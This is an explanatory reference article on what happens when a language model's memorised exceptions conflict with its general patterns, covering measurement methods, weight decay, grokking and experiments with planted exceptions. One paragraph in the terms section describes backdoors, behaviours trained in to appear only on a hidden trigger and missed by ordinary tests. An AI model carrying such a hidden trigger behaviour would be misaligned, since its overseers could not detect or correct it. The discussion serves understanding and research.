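# Memorised exceptions and general patterns in language models: which wins under further training, and what adversarial training changes

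## What a memorised exception is and how the conflict is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). From training on very large collections of text, the model learns patterns that hold across many documents, from grammar to stock phrases, and also memorises some passages almost word for word. Most of a memorised passage fits the general patterns. Where it departs from them, the memorised continuation and the one that fits the pattern compete for the higher probability. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of over 250 studies, frames many weaknesses of language models as learned patterns applied too widely or too narrowly. When a pattern overrides a memorised passage that was right, the model has applied the pattern too widely.

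### One proverb with two endings

In nearly every document that contains the words "It is no use crying over spilt", the next word is "milk". But one document in the training data, say a decorator's newsletter, might have "paint" instead.

The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four words, and so does this example. The candidates are "milk", "paint", "water" and "wine", with logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 403, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.973, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002.

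Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The log-loss at a position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. A document that ends in "milk" has a loss of 0.027, while the newsletter has a loss of about 4.0, roughly 150 times as much. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, so the newsletter's update raises the probability of "paint" and each ordinary document's update raises the probability of "milk". One presentation of an example during training is an *exposure*. An example's *training signal* is the size and direction of the update it causes, which depends on its loss, its weight, its repetitions and the learning rate (the size of each step). An exception starts with a large loss at each exposure but has very few exposures.

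The *general pattern*, also called the rule or the heuristic, is a regularity that predicts the next token across many contexts. The *memorised exception* is a continuation that contradicts the pattern and that the model has learned for one particular context. The text it follows is called the *exceptional context*. Here, the pattern predicts "milk" and the exception is "paint".

Whether a phrase is an exception or a pattern depends on what it is compared with. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same proverb to make a different contrast. A model that relied only on what people spill would continue with wine, water or juice, so it must have memorised the proverb to produce "milk". The proverb is therefore an exception to the ordinary meaning of "spilt", but it is the pattern when compared with the newsletter, because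 it recurs in a great many contexts.

The difficulty of the conflict depends on the text before the proverb. If the newsletter leads up to it with a paragraph about a ladder and a tin of green gloss, the exception has a context that occurs nowhere else. A network with enough capacity can then predict "paint" there and "milk" everywhere else with almost no added loss. If the newsletter opens with the proverb, as other documents also do, the same context appears in the data with both continuations. No network, however large, can then be right every time, and the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities of "paint" and "milk" match how often each follows that context in the data.

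An experimenter can accidentally turn an exception with its own context into one with a shared context by cutting the prompt short. If the prompt keeps seven words of the proverb but leaves out the ladder, the expected next word is "milk". Prompt length has a large effect. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted 33% of their test sequences from a model with 6 billion parameters when they supplied 50 tokens of preceding text, and 65% with 450 tokens.

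### Margin and probability

The most direct measure of the conflict is the *margin*, the logit of the exceptional token minus the logit of the token that the pattern predicts. A positive margin means that the exception wins. In the example, the margin is 2 − 6 = −4. Since softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, the margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and a margin of −4 means that "milk" is about 55 times as likely as "paint". The margin is continuous, so it shows the exception getting stronger or weaker relative to the pattern long before the winner changes.

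The margin compares only two tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments on network internals, warn that a logit difference misses any change that shifts both logits equally. Suppose that later training shifts the logits to −3 for "milk", −1 for "paint" and 5 for "water". The margin is now +2, so the exception beats the pattern by this measure, but the model will almost always write "water".

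The probability of the exceptional token, about 0.0025, reveals that failure. But the same change in logits moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If "milk" and "paint" are the only candidates, moving the margin from −6 to −4 raises "paint" from 0.2% to 1.8%, while moving it from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A study that reports only probabilities may therefore find almost no effect from training that raised the exception's margin substantially. The choice of measure can change results in real models too. In experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject stood out with a ratio of 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference.

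Neither number identifies where a preference came from. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared sentences from the training data with versions in which a near-synonym replaced one of the author's words. The original scored better by a median of about 0.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms), and it did so in 92 to 100% of pairs at every model size. The paper attributes this gap to the author's word suiting the sentence better, not to memory. On this account, the comparison measures word choice across the range of ordinary text and begins to measure something else only when a sentence has more than about a thousand copies in the training data. A margin in favour of "paint" after a paragraph about decorating may likewise not come from memory, since "paint" is a sensible word there even for a model that was never trained on the newsletter.

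### Exact match under greedy decoding

The most common test in the literature uses the model's output rather than the scores. Carlini and colleagues count a string as extractable if the model, prompted with the words that precede the string in the training data, produces it exactly under greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. They required a match over 50 tokens.

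For a single contested word, this reduces a continuous quantity to an either-or result. The table again uses the assumption that the probabilities of "milk" and "paint" sum to 1.

| Margin | Probability of "paint" | Log-loss on "paint" | Greedy output | "Paint" in 100 random samples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | milk | 2 |
| −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.71 | milk | 49 |
| +0.04 | 0.51 | 0.67 | paint | 51 |
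| +4 | 0.982 | 0.02 | paint | 98 |

At 0.49 the exception loses every time and at 0.51 it wins every time, although the margin has moved by only 0.08. From 0.51 to 0.982 the margin moves by almost 4 and the test registers nothing. If a hundred exceptions all sat near the boundary, a trivial amount of further training could take the recitation rate from 100% to zero, and a reader would think that the model had forgotten them. (With more than two candidates the boundary is not at one half. A token with a probability of 0.3 wins if every other token has less.)

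Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) describe a case from Pythia 12B in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The model's first choice matched the training text for 36 tokens. At the next position the true token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and diverged from the text. The passage was therefore not extractable by the greedy test. However, every later token ranked first once the correct token was in place, and random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens reproduced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so 17 attempts give a 95% chance of extracting this passage.

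Some researchers count a passage as memorised even if the model gets a few tokens wrong. That is reasonable for studying privacy or copyright, but it can be a mistake here. If a model recites the rest of the newsletter correctly but writes "milk", it has lost the exception, yet a test that tolerates five wrong tokens would count this as a success.

An exact match can also overstate memory, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable passages dated after that data ended, which it could not have memorised. Over 10 tokens, it correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of its apparent recitation could be explained by predictable text. Over 50 tokens, the figures were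 0.74% and 0.04%. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) had raised a further doubt by showing that a model can complete a text whose exact wording was absent from its training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that such tests count near-duplicates of training text as unseen, and that a match well above a proper baseline is still good evidence of memorisation. Their reply seems right, and guessing is less of a problem for exceptions anyway, because the general pattern predicts a different word where the two conflict.

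Haviv and colleagues made use of this by choosing the words in advance. They collected idioms whose last word is the only correct ending and follows only from the whole phrase. They discarded idioms that were short, that other models could complete from a fragment, or whose ending was close in meaning to a word in the prompt. The larger of their two GPT-2 models completed 392 of the remaining 814. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) uses a similar last-word test, but its pass mark for open-source models is looser. They pass if the first token of the ending is among their five most likely, so an idiom can count as memorised even when its margin is clearly negative.

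### Training with and without the example

Counterfactual memorisation removes most of the doubt about where a preference came from. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x.

To estimate it, they trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. Carlini and colleagues reject such measures for large models because they require hundreds or thousands of training runs.

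The measure can also miss memorised text. Zhang and colleagues measured performance as the share of tokens predicted correctly, averaged over the document. In a newsletter of 200 tokens, "paint" can contribute at most 0.005 to that score, which is too little to notice. If the data contains ten copies of the newsletter, removing one leaves nine, so the difference falls towards zero even though the model knows the text perfectly. Very difficult texts also score low, but this is because even the models that had seen them failed to learn them.

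The definition allows any measure of performance, however, and the margin at the contested word is the natural one here. If the margin averages −4 in models trained without the newsletter and −1 in models trained with it, the newsletter has made "paint" about 20 times more likely relative to "milk", but the model still writes "milk". An exception can therefore be memorised without winning, and a recitation test detects only whether it wins. An experimenter who plants exceptions in the data can make the comparison fairly easily by training matched models with and without them.

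### Terms for what happens afterwards

*Further training* is any training after the model has learned the exception, whether or not the exception appears in it. A *counterexample* is a training example that pairs the exceptional context with the continuation that the pattern predicts, such as the ladder and the green gloss followed by "milk". If the exception has its own context, an ordinary document containing the proverb strengthens the pattern but is not a counterexample. *Adversarial training* means repeatedly searching for inputs on which the model misbehaves and training it to behave correctly on them. It produces a counterexample only if the search finds the exceptional context.

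An exception that disappears from a model's output may have been suppressed or erased. In *suppression*, the model stops producing the exception but may still store it. In *erasure*, the stored information is gone, and relearning the exception is no faster than learning it for the first time. Output alone is a poor guide to which has occurred. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B, which they had not trained to hide anything, has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that 100,000 samples per passage would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word.

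A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Like a memorised exception, it contradicts what the model does everywhere else, and ordinary tests don't reveal it because they lack the trigger. But a backdoor applies to more inputs. "Paint" belongs to one passage, whereas a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, usually works in any prompt that contains it, including prompts that were never in the training data. A backdoor is therefore closer to a small rule with a narrow condition, and every planted example adds to its training signal. For this reason, a backdoor that survives further training is weak evidence that a sentence from one document would survive it. Adversarial training also has to search for different inputs in each case, because any prompt with the trigger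 will expose a backdoor, while the newsletter's exception may appear only after the newsletter's own words.

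## What the training objective predicts

In a shared context, the log-loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies, and a short derivation gives the exact values. Suppose that one context occurs k times with "paint" and a times with "milk", and that the network gives "paint" a probability p. If these are the only candidates, the total loss at those positions is

−k·ln p − a·ln(1 − p).

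Setting the derivative to zero gives k/p = a/(1 − p), so the best probability is p = k/(k + a) and the best margin is ln(k/a). With one newsletter among a thousand documents that share the context, p is 0.001 and the margin is −6.9. The exception is more probable than the regular continuation only if it appears more often in the training data. Further training does not change this, since it only brings the network's probability for the exception closer to 0.001.

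If the exception has its own context, a is zero and the best probability is 1. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss further. Memorising such an exception therefore always lowers the loss, even if it appears once against a million ordinary documents. If the model still follows the pattern, the cause is something other than the log-loss. The network may lack the capacity to separate the contexts, training may stop too early, or regularisation may penalise large or complicated solutions. The usual form of regularisation is weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero during training.

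### A model with two weights

A model with only two parameters is enough to show how regularisation decides the contest. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published source. A shared weight s supports "milk" wherever the proverb occurs, and a specific weight c supports "paint" in the exceptional context alone. The data contains n regular examples, where the margin is −s, and k exposures of the exception, where the margin is c − s. The quantity that training minimises is

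n·ln(1 + e^(−s)) + k·ln(1 + e^(s − c)) + (λ/2)(s² + c²),

where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. At the minimum the slope is zero in both directions, which gives two conditions:

λc = k/(1 + e^(c − s)) and λ(s + c) = n/(1 + e^s).

In the first condition, the k exposures push c upwards with a force of at most k, while decay pulls it back with a force of λc. The specific weight can therefore never exceed k/λ. At a tie c equals s, so the first condition makes both weights k/(2λ). Putting that into the second gives the number of exposures at which pattern and exception draw level:

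k(1 + e^(k/2λ)) = n.

With λ = 1, the tie falls at about 5.6 exposures for n = 100, 9.3 for n = 1,000, 13.3 for n = 10,000 and 17.3 for n = 100,000. The number of exposures needed for a tie grows roughly with the logarithm of n, rising by only about four for each tenfold increase in regular examples. This is because a regular example contributes almost no gradient once the model predicts it well, so the thousandth "milk" adds very little to s.

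The solution for n = 1,000 and λ = 1 shows what happens on either side of the tie.

| Exposures k | Shared weight s | Specific weight c | Margin | Probability of "paint" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 0.98 | −4.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.76 | 3.71 | −1.1 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 4.75 | +0.1 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 4.58 | 5.54 | +1.0 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 4.51 | 6.42 | +1.9 | 0.87 |

Twenty exposures among 1,020 examples give "paint" a probability of 0.72 when it has its own weight. If the context were shared, the best probability would be 20/1,020, or about 0.02. The probability rises smoothly with the number of exposures, with no jump at the tie on the tenth.

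Weaker weight decay favours the exception. At n = 1,000, the exception and the pattern tie at 56 exposures when λ = 10 and at 1.3 when λ = 0.1. The number of exposures needed for a tie approaches zero as λ does, which matches the result for the plain loss. Stopping early favours the pattern. If both weights start at zero and k = 20, the initial push is 490 on the pattern weight s and 10 on the exception weight c, so the model learns the pattern long before the exception, regardless of which would win if training continued.

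The logarithm depends on λ staying fixed while the total loss grows with the data. Researchers often set weight decay against the *average* loss per example, which amounts to raising λ in proportion to the size of the dataset. The threshold is then a fixed share of the data, so going from 1,000 regular examples to 10,000 raises it from 9.3 exposures to 93. Whether an exception needs a certain number of exposures or a certain frequency therefore depends on how the penalty scales with the data, and a result from one training set-up may not hold in another.

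The result also depends on whether the k examples are copies of one exception or k different exceptions. Ten copies of the newsletter share one weight and together override the pattern. Ten one-off exceptions in separate contexts each have their own weight, and with λ = 1 none of those weights can exceed 1. They can override the pattern only if s falls sharply, which takes about 754 such exceptions against 1,000 regular examples. By then, the probability of "milk" in ordinary contexts is only 0.62.

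In a real network, each parameter affects more than one context, so learning or losing one exception disturbs others. The balance the model describes also holds only while the exceptions stay in the training data. Once they are removed, decay reduces c because nothing pushes it back up.

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Linguists have long asked a related question about children, who learn that English verbs add "-ed" in the past tense although many of the most common verbs do not. The best-known numerical answer is the linguist Charles Yang's tolerance principle. In *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, Yang (2016) assumes that a speaker finds the form of a word by going through a list one item at a time. If the speaker has a rule, they check the exceptions first, in order of frequency, and apply the rule only if none of them matches. Without a rule, the speaker goes through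 a list of every word in order of frequency. The learner adopts whichever arrangement is faster on average.

Yang also assumes Zipf's law, under which the r-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/r. Write H_N for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Listing all N words then takes N/H_N steps on average. A rule with e exceptions takes

(e/N)·(e/H_e) + (1 − e/N)·e

steps, because each of the N − e regular words has to wait for e rejections. For 100 verbs, the full list takes 19.3 steps. The rule takes 19.1 with 23 exceptions and 19.8 with 24, so it is worth having up to 23. For large N the boundary is close to N/ln N, which is the form in which the principle is usually stated. It allows about 145 exceptions among 1,000 words and 1,086 among 10,000.

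The share of exceptions that a pattern can tolerate falls as the vocabulary grows. In *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (Yang, 2023), a pattern that covers six words out of ten is productive, meaning that speakers extend it to new words, because ten words allow four exceptions. A pattern that covers eight out of fourteen is not productive, because it has six exceptions and fourteen words allow only five. English has about 120 irregular verbs in common use, and by the formula a speaker needs to know about 800 verbs before "-ed" can tolerate that many. Young children at first know too many irregular verbs for "-ed" to be productive, since 54 of the 100 most frequent verbs in speech addressed to them are irregular. They begin to overregularise only after they have learned enough regular verbs, applying the general pattern to exceptions, as in "goed". Yang cites rates of 8 to 10%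 for such errors and 0.2% for the reverse error of treating a regular verb as irregular.

*Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (Alves, 2022) separates the assumptions behind the formula N/ln N: a serial search that checks exceptions first, Zipf's law with an exponent of exactly 1, and a large N. The large N matters less than it might, since experiments with artificial languages have found the threshold at N = 9. The formula depends mostly on the serial search. Yang cites German participles as evidence for this search, although he calls the direct evidence tentative. Adults produced irregular forms 37 milliseconds faster than regular ones of matched frequency, and children produced them 105 milliseconds faster. A neural network has no such list to search and takes the same number of steps to process a regular verb as an irregular one, so there is little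 reason to expect N/ln N to apply to it. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) found no significant jump in a small model's learning at the threshold.

The principle also differs from the two-weight model in what it predicts, which is whether a rule extends to new words. It uses counts of types, so a verb heard a thousand times counts once. It does not predict whether an exception wins in its own context, because both of Yang's arrangements list the exception and return it. On his account, a child who says "goed" has a productive rule and an imperfect memory of "went".

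Luck and Mehta (2023), who apply methods from statistical physics to language change, replace search time with storage. Their learner sorts N verbs into groups that conjugate alike and gives some groups a rule. The total memory cost is

I = C·R + E,

where R is the number of rules, E is the number of verbs left over as exceptions, and C, which is greater than 1, is the cost of a rule measured in exceptions. A group therefore deserves a rule when it has more than C members. If group sizes shrink exponentially down the ranking, at a rate μ, the number of exceptions levels off at about C/μ however many verbs the language has. With C = 5 and μ = 0.1, for instance, it stays near 50. If group sizes follow a power law, the exceptions keep increasing, but more slowly than N. Luck and Mehta conclude that the tolerance threshold is far too high. The comparison is not quite fair, because they calculate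 how many exceptions the cheapest grammar leaves over, whereas Yang calculates how many a rule could bear. Their account also assumes that every exception costs the same to store and that a stored exception never fails.

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the learner's observations under that hypothesis. *A Theory of Language Learning* (Worden, 2021), first written in 1996, describes a learner that needs about six examples to learn a word with all its syntax and meaning. It learns exceptions from implicit negative evidence, which is the repeated absence of the form that a rule predicts.

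Suppose the prior odds are one in a million that a context always continues with "paint", and that under the ordinary pattern "paint" would appear there one time in ten. Each sighting multiplies the odds of an exception by ten, so six sightings make them even. If the ordinary pattern would produce "paint" only one time in fifty, four sightings are enough to favour the exception. The number of sightings needed rises with the logarithm of the prior odds against the exception. If those odds grow in proportion to n, the number of regular cases the learner has seen, the number of sightings needed grows with ln n.

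That matches the two-weight model with a fixed λ. A squared penalty on a weight is mathematically equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the two-weight solution is the most probable pair of weights given that prior and the data. But this Bayesian reading assumes that the sightings are independent. A learner that accounted for reprinting would treat ten reprints of one newsletter as one piece of evidence about how people continue the proverb, whereas log-loss counts all ten.

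### Circuit efficiency and grokking

Weight decay has a further effect that a model with one weight per side cannot show. In a larger network, a general mechanism can replace many separate memories. The clearest case is *grokking*, in which a network first fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then begins to get the new ones right after much more training on the same examples.

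Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking, the delayed change from memorising to generalising, to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn an input into logits. One circuit memorises the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Both fit the training data, so the log-loss alone does not distinguish between them. They differ in *efficiency*, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm (the overall size of its parameters). Larger logits on correct answers reduce the log-loss, while weight decay penalises the parameters that produce them. Training can therefore reduce the sum of the log-loss and the weight-decay penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other. The change is delayed because the network learns the general circuit more slowly.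 In a simplified simulation, grokking disappeared when Varma and colleagues made the general circuit less efficient, and also when they let both circuits develop at the same speed.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. The general circuit already handles a new example that follows the rule, so it needs no extra parameters. The memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The two are equally efficient at what the paper calls the *critical dataset size*. Continued training should favour the general circuit on datasets larger than this and the memorising circuit on smaller ones.

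Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers (the network design that most language models use) on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero whenever it reaches 113. To measure memorisation on its own, they trained networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. These networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same logits as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. They then continued training networks that had mastered the full set of sums on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call *ungrokking*. The networks had seen no examples that contradicted the rule, and lost it only because a smaller set can be memorised with a smaller parameter norm.

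In Varma's experiments, the point of collapse was the same for every strength of weight decay tested, as the theory predicts, because decay scales the penalty on both circuits alike. In the two-weight model, the threshold moves with λ. The results differ because Varma's circuits agree on every training example, whereas a memorised exception contradicts the rule. Forgetting the exception therefore always raises the log-loss, but under stronger weight decay the reduction in the penalty can outweigh that increase.

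For the same reason, grokking is a poor model of an exception that remains in the training data. The general circuit can replace a thousand memorised sums because it returns the same answers, but it can't replace the memory that the newsletter says "paint", because the general pattern gives a different answer there. The efficiency argument does suggest that a network will stop storing regular cases separately once it has learned the rule, and that each exception will become harder to store as the number of exceptions grows.

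Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits can coexist. In 200 runs with datasets slightly above that size, at least six settled at intermediate accuracy on new sums, one of them at 83%. Many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised. A single test can therefore take place while the balance between the two circuits is still changing.

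Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has limits. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and they suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. In modular addition, a network can either learn an efficient rule slowly or memorise answers quickly but inefficiently, with nothing in between. A language model's predictions combine the output of many circuits, which probably differ widely in how efficient they are and how fast they are learned, so there is no reason to expect one sharp critical size for language.

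### When memorising exceptions helps, and when it gets in the way

Memorisation can improve predictions on new data as well as reduce training loss. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, so a dataset contains many subpopulations with only one example. If the learner cannot infer the right label for such an example from the rest of the data, it can fit the example only by memorising it.

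Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that they will hardly ever recur, and memorising them is useless. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which are likely to turn up again. One example is not enough to tell the two apart, so a learner has to memorise both to benefit from the second kind.

Feldman turns this into a bound. The learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of singletons that it fails to fit. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the data:

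τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is a subpopulation's frequency and E is the average over the possible frequencies. For 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, each unfitted singleton costs about 0.47/n. Singletons make up about 17% of the sample. With ten equally common labels, a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than it need be, when the best achievable error is about 15%.

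As evidence, Feldman cites training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example, which prevents models from memorising individual labels. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, one model reached 82.7% accuracy with private training and 92.8% with ordinary training. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the gap was only 1.2 points. Private training also adds noise, however, so the lost memorisation may not account for the whole difference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports later mathematical support for the claim that models must memorise singletons, but adds that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

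Whether the argument applies to the newsletter depends on the context in which the proverb appears. If decorators' newsletters form their own small subpopulation, a model that memorises "paint" after the mention of the ladder may predict the next issue better. If the newsletter opens with the bare proverb, it belongs to a large subpopulation in which all the other examples end in "milk". Feldman notes that memorising a contrary label in that case is unnecessary and can do harm. This agrees with the ratio k/(k + a), which gives the lone "paint" almost no probability.

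Researchers had found something similar in language tasks two decades earlier. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (1998), Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel tested a program that stores every training example and classifies a new case by its most similar stored ones. The tasks were predicting pronunciation, tagging parts of speech, attaching prepositional phrases and detecting simple noun phrases, with between about 24,000 and a million examples per task. Accuracy tended to fall when they removed the least typical examples from memory, or those most likely to predict the wrong class for their neighbours. Decision trees, which summarise the examples in a branching set of tests, also often did worse than the full memory, and the loss was larger the more they abstracted away from exceptions.

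Their explanation is that exceptions in language come in small groups. An odd spelling in one word often recurs in a few others, so an example that looks like an error may be the only guide to the next word in its group. Storing the example helps only if the program applies it to similar cases, so this gives little reason to store a sentence that has no similar cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the case for memorisation, arguing that a model can combine separately memorised rare features in new ways.

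*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024; published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025) describes the opposite effect. In its example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels, using training pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so the classifier learns it first. The cows on sand are then exceptions to a false rule. If the classifier can memorise them from incidental details of each picture, it reaches zero training loss without learning to recognise the animal, which it would eventually have to do if it could not memorise them.

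Their simulated version of this task gives each input a true feature, a misleading feature that matches the label in 90% of training cases, and random details unique to the example. The misleading feature is five times as strong, which makes it quicker to learn. A model trained without the random details relies on the true feature and correctly handles new minority cases, where the misleading feature doesn't match the label, but a model trained with them memorises the minority cases in its training data and fails on new ones. Bayat and colleagues prove the result for a linear model. If the inputs have enough random details and the misleading feature is quick enough to learn, then as the dataset grows, the model's predictions on new examples come to follow the misleading feature almost always, even though its training accuracy is perfect.

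The cause is the same shrinking push that limits s in the two-weight model. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to its remaining error. Once the specific weight has raised the probability of "paint" to 0.87, only 13% of the original push remains to strengthen any other feature that might have explained the exception, such as a general link between talk of decorating and the word "paint".

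Real images show a similar pattern. On Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs land and water birds with matching or mismatched backgrounds, ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 72.6% on the worst group. Minority pictures also had higher memorisation scores. Bayat and colleagues then gave more weight in training to examples that a model predicts badly when it has not seen them. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 88.1% and lowered the average to 90.4%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, while the average fell from 95.6% to 92.4%.

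Feldman and Bayat's group disagree because they assume different things about the exceptions. Feldman assumes that nothing else in the data reveals a singleton's label, so memorising it doesn't displace a better explanation. In the cows and camels example, a better explanation exists, and memorisation removes the training signal that would lead the model to it. Bayat and colleagues accept that both cases occur. In a regression experiment, they trained a model on a true pattern with noisy targets and varied the strength of the details unique to each example. When the details were weak, the model learned the pattern and memorised only the noise, which did no harm on new data. When they were ten times as strong, the model relied on them and learned the pattern only in part.

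Training order may matter as well. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) proposes making a language model memorise material by rote, then fine-tuning it on the meaning so that it can generalise from what it has stored. If that works reliably, later training can supply a new incentive to replace the lost one. For a one-off such as the newsletter, the training data alone may not be enough to tell whether "paint" is an accident of one document or the only visible instance of a rule about decorators.

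## Models trained from scratch on rules with planted exceptions

An experimenter who writes the training data knows which examples follow the rule and which contradict it, so nobody has to guess whether a case like "paint" is an accident or part of a wider regularity. The experimenter can also change the number of exceptions without changing anything else. But the models are small and their languages are artificial, and some of the networks discussed here add numbers or fit curves instead of processing language.

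### The past-tense debate

The best-known early work is a neural network, described by David Rumelhart and James McClelland in 1986, that learned to produce the past tenses of English verbs. It became part of a long dispute over whether rule-like behaviour needs explicit symbolic rules or can emerge in a network that has none. Children's errors were central to that dispute. A child may say "went" at first, switch to "goed", and later go back to "went". This fall and recovery in accuracy on irregular verbs is called *U-shaped learning*.

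A child who says "goed" may not have learned "went" yet, but one who said "went" last month had learned the exception and stopped using it while learning more about the rule. Further training might have the same effect on a language model. A wrong answer halfway through training is consistent with either history, so an experiment has to track the exception from the start.

### How much evidence an exception needs

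In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) planted exceptions in an artificial translation task. The input consists of editing instructions followed by a string of letters, and the correct output is the edited string. The instruction "echo" repeats the last letter and "reverse" reverses the order of the letters, so "reverse echo A B C" should produce C C B A. Hupkes and colleagues gave four pairs of instructions a different meaning whenever the two occurred together, so that the same input produces A B C C instead. The training data never showed these pairs with their regular meaning, so a model could produce C C B A only by applying what it had learned from the rest of the data.

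The training set held about 85,000 examples. Hupkes and colleagues set the number of exceptions to 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the occurrences of the rarer instruction in each pair, so an instruction that occurs 20,000 times would have 2, 10, 20 or 100 exceptions. They trained an LSTM (which reads the input one token at a time), a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring tokens) and a transformer three times each, for up to 25 passes through the data. They recorded how often each model's output on the exceptions matched the rule, the exception or neither.

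All three models overregularised. At an exception rate of 0.1%, the transformer at its peak applied the rule to 88% of the exceptions, the convolutional network to 79% and the LSTM to 68%. The transformer and the convolutional network then gradually switched to the exceptional answers. The LSTM also stopped following the rule, but it often produced a string that was neither the regular answer nor the exceptional one. At 0.5%, the models hardly overregularised. At 0.01%, the transformer and the LSTM still followed the rule when training converged, and only the convolutional network had memorised some of the exceptions.

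The transformer's higher peak does not necessarily mean that it preferred rules more strongly. A model that often misapplies the rule in ordinary cases will also often fail to apply it to exceptions. The LSTM got only 79% of ordinary test examples right, compared with 85% for the convolutional network and 92% for the transformer. Dividing each model's peak by its ordinary accuracy gives 0.86, 0.93 and 0.96 respectively, a much narrower spread. Hupkes and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions about the architectures, because they took the training settings from earlier work and did not tune them.

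The transformer and the convolutional network learned the rule first and the exception later. This order agrees with the two-weight model, in which the many regular examples dominate the early updates. It is not U-shaped learning, because neither network had an early period of success on the exception.

These exceptions also had an advantage over the decorator's newsletter. The new meaning of "reverse echo" applied to any letters, so every example of the pair supported the same narrow rule, much as every planted example supports a backdoor. One-off exceptions would probably each need more exposures. Hupkes and colleagues tested the models on exceptions from the training data, so the results do not show whether a model had memorised each string or learned the narrow rule. They also do not show whether the number of exceptions matters or their share of the data, because the size of the dataset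 stayed the same.

Some of the difficulty might have nothing to do with the rule, because a network may need many presentations to memorise anything. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured how many presentations it needs when there is no competing rule. They trained transformers on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, with sequence frequencies that followed Zipf's law. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

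The models needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence as training went on. They usually memorised rare sequences late, so these took fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times as rare needed only about a fifth as many. Larger models also memorised faster, and the largest one-layer models needed only two presentations for some sequences. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the whole training set with new random sequences, a one-layer model with 57 million parameters memorised some of them after a single presentation. By the end of training on the new set, the models had forgotten the old one. Nguyen and colleagues call the speed-up *meta-memorisation*. They attribute it to the attention layers learning a general way to identify the current sequence, which makes every later sequence easier to store.

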